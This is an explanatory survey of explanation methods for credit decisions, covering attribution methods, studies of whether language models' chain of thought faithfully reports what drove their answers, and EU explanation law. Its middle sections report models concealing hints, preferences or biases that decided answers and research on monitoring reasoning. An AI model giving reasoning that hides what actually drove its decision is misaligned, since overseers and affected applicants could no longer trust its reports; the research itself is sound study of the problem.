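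Planting a rule in the data does not guarantee that a model will learn it. *AttributionLab* (2023) reports a network that reached 100% accuracy using planted features in the corner of each picture, while ignoring the central ones its designers meant it to use. An analyst who trusted the design would have marked a correct attribution to the corner features as wrong. The paper therefore sets the network's weights by hand, so that the researchers know what it computes. Such networks may differ from trained ones, so the paper uses the test to reject bad methods, not to prove that a method works in general.

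*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared five methods for tabular data, including SHAP and LIME, on three artificial tasks where the correct attribution for each case could be derived. The paper's new method did well on these tasks. On real data, the methods scored close together and none was best overall.

The tests can also conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which the attribution method that ranked highest on one test often ranked lowest on another. They warn against scoring an attribution by how well it matches the evidence a person would have picked, since the model may have used different evidence.

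### When methods disagree

Analysts often compare several explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

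The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. One model, a neural network, used seven inputs to predict whether the COMPAS tool would rate a defendant as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and more still on news text. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where they ranked large patches instead of single pixels.

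Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Sarpong and Commey reply that analysts can learn nothing about the model from many of these conflicts. Two methods may measure different things because they use different reference cases, which is how the refused applicant's income got both 0 and −10, or because they fill in missing inputs differently. They advise analysts to match these settings and check that neither method is a rough estimate before reporting a disagreement. This would help a data scientist who controls the software, but an applicant who receives two conflicting lists of reasons has no access to the settings.

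*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can adjust, and trains the model so that the methods agree more about it. Less disagreement makes an analyst's work easier, but two methods can agree and still both leave out the same part of the model.

### Attributions no better than a guess

A refused applicant might read a positive attribution for income as a sign that earning more would help. But her bank and another bank might use different models, and she may not be able to tell the models apart from the attribution alone.

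Sean, another applicant, also earns €40,000, and both banks compare their customers with someone who earns €30,000. At the first applicant's bank, each extra €1,000 adds 0.5 to the score, so her income gets an attribution of +5. At Sean's bank, the score rises by 7 between incomes of €30,000 and €36,000 and then falls by 0.5 for each extra €1,000, so his income also gets +5. Despite the identical attributions, a raise to €41,000 would improve her score by 0.5 and lower his by the same amount.

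Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference value. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

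Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether more income would raise the score. Let a be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models in which it would, and b the lowest over all those in which it would not. The theorem states that

a + b ≤ 1

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin would give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

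The theorem assumes that some of the reference cases fall outside the range of changes the person cares about, and that the model could be any of a wide variety of functions, as a reasonably large neural network could. If the model is known to be linear, the attribution gives the right answer. Requiring a guarantee over all possible models may be too strict, since training may seldom produce the ones on which attributions fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed one input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images.

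They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on cases that would show it. To find out whether more income would help, the bank could enter the same application with incomes of 41, 42 and so on, and compare the scores.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend this kind of result to counterfactuals and anchors. They ask whether an explanation lets the person who receives it rule out any possibilities for how the model treats other cases.

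Their definition starts with F, the set of all models that the recipient considers possible. Once she knows the output for her own case, x₀, only the models that give this output remain. This smaller set is F_predict. The explanation may reduce it again, to F_explain, the models that would also give her this explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other cases. Each remaining model produces a list of outputs for that sample. The explanation is informative if, for samples of sufficient size,

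Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the first set of lists is a proper subset of the second. So there must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out a previously possible list of outputs.

Suppose an applicant knows that her score is a straight-line function of income and that her income of 40 gives a score of −2. Many lines pass through that point, but only one has a slope of 0.5. If the bank tells her that this is the slope, she can calculate the score for any income. The slope is a gradient explanation, and here it is as informative as an explanation can be.

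If the bank might use any differentiable function, meaning any smooth curve, the slope at 40 does not rule out any scores she might find in a finite sample of other values. A curve can have a slope of 0.5 at 40, then bend to pass through any scores at 41, 45 and 50. Limiting the curve's steepness does not help, since it can still bend sharply.

A limit on how fast the slope can change does narrow the range of possible scores. If the slope changes by at most 0.1 for each extra thousand euros, it must be between 0.4 and 0.6 at an income of 41 thousand euros, and the score there must be between −1.55 and −1.45. The following table gives the corresponding results for the other methods. A decision tree's depth is the number of questions on its longest path.

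| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Slopes are limited and cannot change too fast |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
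| Anchor without exceptions | – | Always, for trees |

An ordinary counterfactual reveals the decision at one other point, and a random sample will almost never include that point. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest reveals much more, because every closer case must have the original decision. If the refused applicant knew that raising her income to 44 was the smallest change, on her bank's scale, that would get her the loan, she could work out that cutting her debt by 1.5 would not be enough. Software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

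SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one value with the applicant, such as the same income. A tree of unlimited depth can put any finite sample of other people in tiny branches of their own without changing those quantities, so its SHAP values can stay the same whatever it decides about the sample. A tree with a maximum depth of three has at most eight different outputs, and fitting a large enough sample uses all of them, so the SHAP values then restrict what else the tree can do.

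Anchor rules can also be approximate or exact. If a rule holds in 96% of cases, the people in any finite sample could all be among the exceptions. A rule without exceptions, such as refusing everyone with a missed payment, a debt above 10 and an income of 40 or less, gives the system's decision for everyone it covers.

Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem. Günther and colleagues show that any finite number of gradients, counterfactuals or SHAP explanations stays uninformative for the same unrestricted sets of models. This does not contradict the advice to run the model on more cases, because each run reveals an output, and the theorem concerns what explanations add to those outputs.

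The definition counts only what a recipient can exclude with certainty, so the inference that a bank is unlikely to use a wildly bending curve doesn't count. The authors leave such arguments from probability to future work. But an explanation qualifies as informative even if it excludes something only in a tiny region around the recipient's case, which may be of no use to her. The authors regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and accept that uninformative explanations can still help developers look for bugs. Their proofs cover tabular data but not images or text.

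### Dishonest providers

These results hold even when the provider is honest. In 2020 researchers showed that a dishonest provider could build a model that discriminated against real people while its LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. Sarpong and Commey recommend that explanation methods try out only realistic cases, but this requires another model of what is realistic, which also has to be checked. Later work cited by Günther and colleagues found that local explanations are hard to audit afterwards. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank discriminates therefore has good reason to test the bank's decisions as well as its explanations.

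### Explanation Cards

A provider that wants to be understood can add the missing information. Günther and colleagues proposed a format for this in October 2026, the Explanation Card, which sets out what a recipient may and may not infer from an explanation. Its main addition for counterfactuals is a region of stability, a range of values within which the advice still holds. If x_C is the counterfactual, f the model's score and t the pass mark, there must be limits l and u on each input such that

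l < x_C < u, and f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

The refused applicant's nearest counterfactual, an income of 44, has no such region. It gives a score of exactly 0, so any fall in income or rise in debt would lead to another refusal. The bank could instead recommend an income of 46, which gives a score of 1. It could then promise on its card to approve her as long as her income stays above 45, her debt stays below 12.5 and she misses no further payments. She would then know that borrowing another 1 to move house could lead to a refusal.

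The researchers made a loan card from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks (DM) in it. The advice still holds if the applicant saves more, but not if they open a checking account, which few people would guess. Changes in housing or other loans don't affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might. According to the card, similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, would get the same advice.

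The paper proves that a counterfactual with a region of stability is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. Knowing only that increasing one input further does no harm is not enough to make the counterfactual informative in that case.

An input's SHAP value does not reliably show how the prediction would change if that input changed. In one paper's example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease and sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a patient of 43 and about 0 for patients of 53. The doctor can't conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were ten years older, because a change in age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. For one patient, the SHAP values for age rose with age among people similar to him, yet his predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only his age.

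The card plots SHAP values for age from the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when each patient's age changes and everything else stays the same. The doctor should treat the plot as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction only if the lines are close together.

A card can also state how much the SHAP values vary among similar patients. If each input's SHAP value stays within εⱼ of the patient's own, the score can differ from the patient's by at most the sum of the εⱼ, because SHAP values add up to the difference between the score and the average. The explanation becomes informative when that sum is small enough.

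The cards can't make a complex model simple. The same heart-disease model produced a usable plot for one patient, but for another the dotted lines were too far apart to be useful. A region of stability might be so small that no applicant could stay inside it. In these cases the card serves as a warning but doesn't give the recipient an explanation she can use. The dotted lines are based on 50 patients, so another patient might fall outside them.

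The loan card was easy to compute because each endpoint of a decision tree already corresponds to a range of values. Other models may need a harder search. The provider has to run this search because it requires access to the model, so an applicant who distrusts the bank's explanation cannot independently check the limits on its card. Researchers also have to design a new card for each method and use, and the SHAP version is still fairly technical. The authors have not yet tested whether people who receive a card draw fewer false conclusions.

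## Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

The loan formula produces only a score, so explaining the score takes a separate method such as SHAP. A language model can write an explanation itself. If the bank gave the model the applicant's file and asked for a decision with reasons, it would refuse the loan and write a fluent paragraph about her debt and missed payment. It could write the same paragraph even if something else in the file, such as her name, had caused the refusal.

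Researchers often treat chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among the medical papers, the share was 38%.

### Computation, reasoning text, summary and later explanation

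A language model's "reasoning" can mean four things. One is its internal computation, the arithmetic its layers perform each time it produces a token. This computation leaves no written record, and researchers can reconstruct only parts of it, for example with attribution graphs.

The model writes its raw chain of thought one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text as a scratchpad. For example, it might write that a debt of 12 is 30% of an income of 40, then use that percentage a few lines later. But the computation behind each token also uses everything else in the file, and the model may never write down what it used.

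Many developers show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. Users can also ask for an explanation afterwards, such as "Why did you refuse her loan?" The model then writes a new text, often without access to its original reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the company's system carries questions and answers over from one step of a conversation to the next but discards the reasoning. The model can then see that it refused the loan, but it has to work out a reason from the visible conversation.

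### Testing reasoning text with hints

Researchers can't simply compare the reasoning text with the internal computation. They can, however, add something to a question that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
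3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) made this test well known. It used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, as Young reports. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail was not evidence of completeness. In a further experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

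Both models are now old. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and collected 10,276 switched answers. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint at an average rate of 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The rate also depended heavily on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for hints stating that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

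These percentages are hard to compare across studies. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests that the difference may be due to his more explicit hints, changes to the model since Anthropic's study, and his broader criteria.

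The measured rate also depends on the judge. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the reasoning had relied on each hint, and also tried a method that began with a keyword search and accepted any matching phrase. For the hint about the professor, the rate was 53.9% with Claude and 97.3% with the other method. A model can mention a professor without indicating that the professor's opinion decided its answer, and only the stricter judge, Claude, would count that as a failure.

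### Preferences hidden in files and e-mails

A bank's language model would seldom receive a hint as blunt as "the answer is C", but the documents it looked up might reveal things about the applicant that should not affect the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation with 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The researchers asked the models for views on questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and supplied material that revealed the user's political leanings, either in a plain summary or through raw e-mails or browsing history. The researchers put this material either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, meaning a lookup in another program.

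They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is stricter than checking for a mention of the user's politics. Their main measure is

unstated adoption = F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that match the user's preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision to tailor. If half the answers match and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

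In all 15 models, V was lower when the material came through a tool than when the user supplied it, and lower for raw documents than for a plain summary. The gap between the two routes ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although the wording of the material was identical. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. The researchers excluded cases in which the model took a firm side without the material, but some of the remaining answers may still have matched the user's preference by chance. Such matches would inflate the estimate of unstated adoption, but they would not obviously explain the difference between routes.

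A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nothing has been planted in the prompt to bias the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same yes-or-no answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the change in argument suggests that the model settled on the answer for some other reason.

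### When a model needs the text to find the answer

A failed hint test shows that the reasoning text left out something that affected the answer, but not that the text had no effect. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes this point about an influential 2023 test. According to the post, the test disproved only the naive view that a question affects the answer solely through the chain of thought.

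*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that a model's written reasoning can strongly affect its answer. The researchers picked items that three models included in over 99% of their answers to certain requests, then inserted hints into the models' reasoning that led away from those items. The share of answers containing the items fell by 73 to 92 percentage points, depending on the model and the hint.

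Reasoning text should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems that the models could neither solve nor guess, and made many of the clues harder to decipher. One clue gave the answer as the length of a line of placeholder Latin plus 4,002. A model that can't work this out internally has to write out some steps.

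METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. In only three did the text plausibly fail both to show the main steps and to mention the clue. This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", the model might write that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR's definition accepts this reasoning because it shows the steps, even though the model invented the dream. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

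METR also gave another language model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. Even unfaithful reasoning can therefore reveal that a model used a clue, at least on a hard mathematics problem, where an answer without a valid derivation looks suspicious.

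A loan refusal is different, because almost any applicant's file contains a respectable reason for refusing. A name or a writing style can also influence a model without any written reasoning steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that on tasks that are too simple, the reasoning may be a rationalisation unrelated to the real computation. METR's findings are therefore encouraging for catching a model that is planning something complicated, but much less useful for checking whether a bank's model penalises informal English.

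### Which developers show the reasoning

Outsiders can run these tests only on models whose raw reasoning they can read, and most leading commercial developers withhold it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking*, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and the OpenAI guide mentioned above describe the developers' current policies. Anthropic and OpenAI give safety or misuse as the reason for showing only summaries, OpenAI in a separate article, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports the reasons Google's staff gave after an outcry over its switch to summaries.

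| Developer | Raw reasoning | Summary | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Never | On request for newer models | "preventing misuse" |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Not for models it hosts | On request | "For safety" |
| Google, June 2026 | No | On request | A cleaner app; few users read the full text |
| DeepSeek, August 2026 | Yes, alongside the answer | No separate summary | None given |

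Unless a customer's software asks for a summary, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return an answer without an account of the reasoning. Anthropic used to show more. Its *使用擴展思考進行構建*, a Chinese edition of its guide to extended thinking, lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 as still returning its full reasoning and directs customers who need the full text from Claude 4 models to the sales team. OpenAI makes the raw reasoning available in its downloadable models, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that run these models themselves can pass it on.

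Anthropic uses a different model to summarize Claude's reasoning. In the company's example, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists three divisions that lead to 21. Readers can check that the divisions are correct, but not that the hidden reasoning contained them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared a small sample of Claude's summaries with the hidden reasoning and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long and sometimes distorted it.

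A summary of a model's reasoning can omit the factor that decided a case either because the raw reasoning never mentioned it or because the summary dropped it. If the raw reasoning mentioned the factor in 70% of cases and the summary kept it in 80% of those, a reader would see it in only 56% of cases. The hint tests measure only the first kind of omission.

A model's final answer may reveal even less than its reasoning text. Young searched both for keywords connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but he told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons, so brevity may explain part of it.

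### Asking a model about itself

An applicant who sees only the answer might ask the model to explain it. Some of the newest Claude models may refuse if asked for their internal reasoning, and Anthropic directs developers to the summary of that reasoning instead. When a model does reply, the quality of its explanation is limited by its access to its own internal processes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* reports that text inserted into models' reasoning traces changed their answers, but the models did not disclose its influence.

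Other researchers have tested whether models have any access to their own internal states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) defines introspection as the ability to report accurately on one's own internal states, where the report is causally connected to those states and could not be made by an outsider without special access. The last condition matters because a model could give a correct report by making a guess that any outsider could make. For example, it could correctly say that it counts missed payments against loan applicants just by knowing how banks usually behave.

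Researchers can test a model's reports about itself by planting an internal state that it could not guess. They find the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as bread, and add it to the model's activity while the model processes an unrelated question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes one such test, in which researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. To succeed, the model has to report a detection before or while it names the concept. Otherwise it might start writing about bread because of the injection, read its own words, and infer that bread was the concept. Researchers also run trials without an injection to measure how often the model falsely claims to detect one.

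*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method on Anthropic's models and concluded that the models have a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness". Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most successful models, detected and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the most favourable settings. *Latent Introspection* found that the signal can be present inside a model but hidden in its ordinary answers. The researchers recovered up to 1.66 bits of information from that signal about which concept they had injected, which is enough to distinguish roughly three equally likely concepts and which random disturbance would not carry.

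These experiments show that some self-reports depend on real internal states, but not that a model can identify why it refused a loan. An injected concept is a single artificial signal, whereas a decision depends on many ordinary ones at once. According to the Anthropic study, it is unclear how its results carry over to more natural conditions.

Predicting its own behaviour is a more practical test of a model, since an applicant mostly wants to know what would change the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites Mayne and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can't reliably produce minimal counterfactuals, the smallest changes to an input that would alter the result. The models changed either too much or too little. A loan model with this weakness might advise an applicant to earn another €20,000 when €4,000 would do, or suggest €2,000,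 which wouldn't be enough.

### What a refused applicant could learn

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences on loan decisions that the reasoning does not mention. They gave seven language models up to 2,500 synthetic applications in two versions that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, religion or tone. For each detail, they measured

effect = approval rate with the detail − approval rate without it

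and checked the cases in which the decision flipped. If no more than 30% of the responses in those cases cited the detail as a reason, they counted it as unmentioned.

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the ratio of debt to income, but approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across all applications, it approved people of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

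Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points without mentioning gender. Three favoured applicants whose English seemed better, and two of those also favoured a formal tone. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Another language model wrote the altered applications, so some may have differed in more than the intended detail. However, the researchers filtered out 42% of the candidate details for this reason.

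A model's reasoning may mention a factor but describe its role falsely. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics and dismissed them as irrelevant to lending. The researchers' check counts a dismissal as a mention, so a model could be influenced by ethnicity, call it irrelevant, and still pass.

Language models sometimes give different groups different reasons even when their decisions barely differ. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on real US mortgage applications. Decisions by a model from the company Mistral barely differed between neighbourhoods with larger and smaller minority populations, but the model gave applicants from minority neighbourhoods different and more numerous reasons for refusal. Instructing the models to avoid bias did not reliably help, and it made them more likely to give these applicants the reason "Other", which is vague and hard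 to contest.

The refused applicant, who has missed one payment, could still use a language model's stated reasons to find errors. If they include two missed payments, she can report the mistake, whether or not it decided her case. If they include a rule that the bank doesn't have, she can challenge that too. She can't tell from them whether they affected the decision, whether the model would have approved a man with the same figures, or whether paying off debt would help.

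The bank can investigate these questions by altering the application and running each version several times, since a language model may decide the same case differently each time. Suppose the model refuses her original application in 18 of 20 runs, the version without the missed payment in 5 of 20, and the version with a man's name in 17 of 20. The missed payment clearly matters, but the small difference for the name could easily be chance. The bank would need many more runs or applicants to detect an effect of two or three percentage points.

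## What European Union law requires

A bank can find out which details led to a credit refusal by changing them and rerunning the application. The applicant can't do that, so she depends on what the bank must tell her. Three European Union (EU) laws require summary explanations: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. None of them entitles her to the full decision logic, and they differ on who must provide the explanation and which decisions they cover.

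| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives it | When | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation in charge of the personal data | The person the data describe | On collecting the data, or within a month of obtaining them elsewhere | Meaningful information about the logic |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same organisation | The same person, on request | Normally within a month of the request | An explanation of how the system reached the result |
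| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation | The same person | After an automated decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer, on request | Since 20 November 2026 | A clear explanation of the credit assessment, including its logic |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Instructions for interpreting and using the output |
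| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person, on request | Formally since 2 August 2026, in effect probably not before 2 December 2027 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to organisations that decide why and how to use people's personal data (controllers). It covers hand-written formulas as well as trained models. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A controller may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

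Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller must tell people in advance about this kind of decision-making, including its significance and likely consequences, and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request. None of these articles mentions a right to have a particular decision explained. That right appears only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a regulation, but they are not binding by themselves.

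Researchers disagreed about what the GDPR would require before it took effect. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that it would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could tell, for example, which inputs mattered most.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from the reasons for one decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, so they can only concern the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggested to them that it too covers only what can be known before a decision. They also noted that the European Parliament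 had wanted to put the explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital. On their reading, people had only a right to be informed that automated decisions take place and roughly how they are made.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be kept separate from explaining a decision. The loan model supports that doubt as long as the applicant has the full formula, because she can put her own figures into it. A general summary would not tell her what decided her case.

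### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

Anyone who wants to use these rights needs to know who made the automated decision. A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, could not establish this after a lender turned her down because of negative information from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered this information a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

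In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) ruled that a credit score can itself be the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA, the credit bureau, had argued that it hadn't decided anything. If the CJEU had agreed, the bureau would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender would have been unable to explain a calculation it had never seen.

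Credit bureaus therefore owe people information about the logic of such scores. They may also produce the scores only under one of the three exceptions in Article 22, because the judges read the article as a ban that applies even if no one invokes it. The judges left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring met the conditions.

The judgment helps an applicant less when the lender treats the score as one of several factors. In the loan example, a bureau that supplied only the number of missed payments would probably not be making a decision about the applicant, because the bank combines that number with income and debt in its own formula. She would have to ask the bureau whether the number was correct and ask the bank how it used the number.

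### The ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. Yet the information the agency gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency also told her that its method had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

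An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. The city authority enforcing the ruling then decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing more. She went to court again, and the Vienna judge appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to give her a list of the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

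The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, the two things that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had distinguished. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that the right to contest a decision would be worth little without an explanation, because people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

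The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judges held that "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" is not enough. A detailed description of every step is not enough either, because it would be neither concise nor easy to understand. A controller that discloses everything can therefore still breach the duty if it offers nothing else. A bank that uses a neural network must find a simple way to explain it, however complex the network is.

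The judges suggested, as one option, telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though they did not use the term or say how to choose among the many changes that might work. They left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK.

A counterfactual alone might not satisfy another part of the judgment, which requires that people can understand which of their personal data the controller used. "You would have got the loan with an income of €44,000" does not show that the bank also counted debt and missed payments. A bare list of SHAP values could be worse, because the applicant might take the 0 for her income to mean that the bank had ignored it. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the court, goes slightly further than the judgment's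 wording by adding that people must understand *how* the controller used their data.

For the loan model, the bank could probably satisfy the judgment with a few sentences, such as: "We used your income, your debt and your payment record. Income counts in your favour, debt and missed payments count against you, and a missed payment counts for more if your debt is above €10,000. You would have got the loan with an income of €44,000 or a debt of €10,000." Including the formula would do no harm, since it is short and the judges objected to complex formulas sent without explanation.

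The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation's accuracy matters legally. An analyst's formula that omits the further deduction of 6 is concise and easy to follow, but it is not the procedure the bank applied to this applicant. The same objection could apply to any surrogate model that gets a person's case wrong. But the judgment contains no measure of fidelity and no test for how much a summary may simplify before it stops describing the real procedure.

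The judges also did not give CK the means to check the agency's explanation, which the Vienna court had asked about. She can see the personal data held on her and correct errors in it, and the agency has to explain why its real assessment differed from what it had told her. But an applicant who receives a plausible explanation still has no general right to see other people's scores, which the expert thought CK would need to test the explanation.

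### Balancing trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold any further information. Austrian law supported this position by generally denying access to personal data whenever access would endanger a business secret. The judges held that EU law does not allow such a rule. The interests have to be weighed in each case, so a country cannot fix the result in advance, and protecting secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

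A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much of it the applicant may see. If the bank wanted to keep its further deduction secret, it would have to show that part of the formula to the authority or court. The applicant might then be allowed to learn that the combination of a missed payment and high debt counts against her, but not that the deduction is 6 points.

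A public body can thus see the disputed logic while the applicant receives a summary, so she no longer has to rely on the bank's claim about what is secret. But she does have to trust that the authority has the staff and time to examine the material properly, which means reading a formula in a simple case and testing the system when it is a large neural network.

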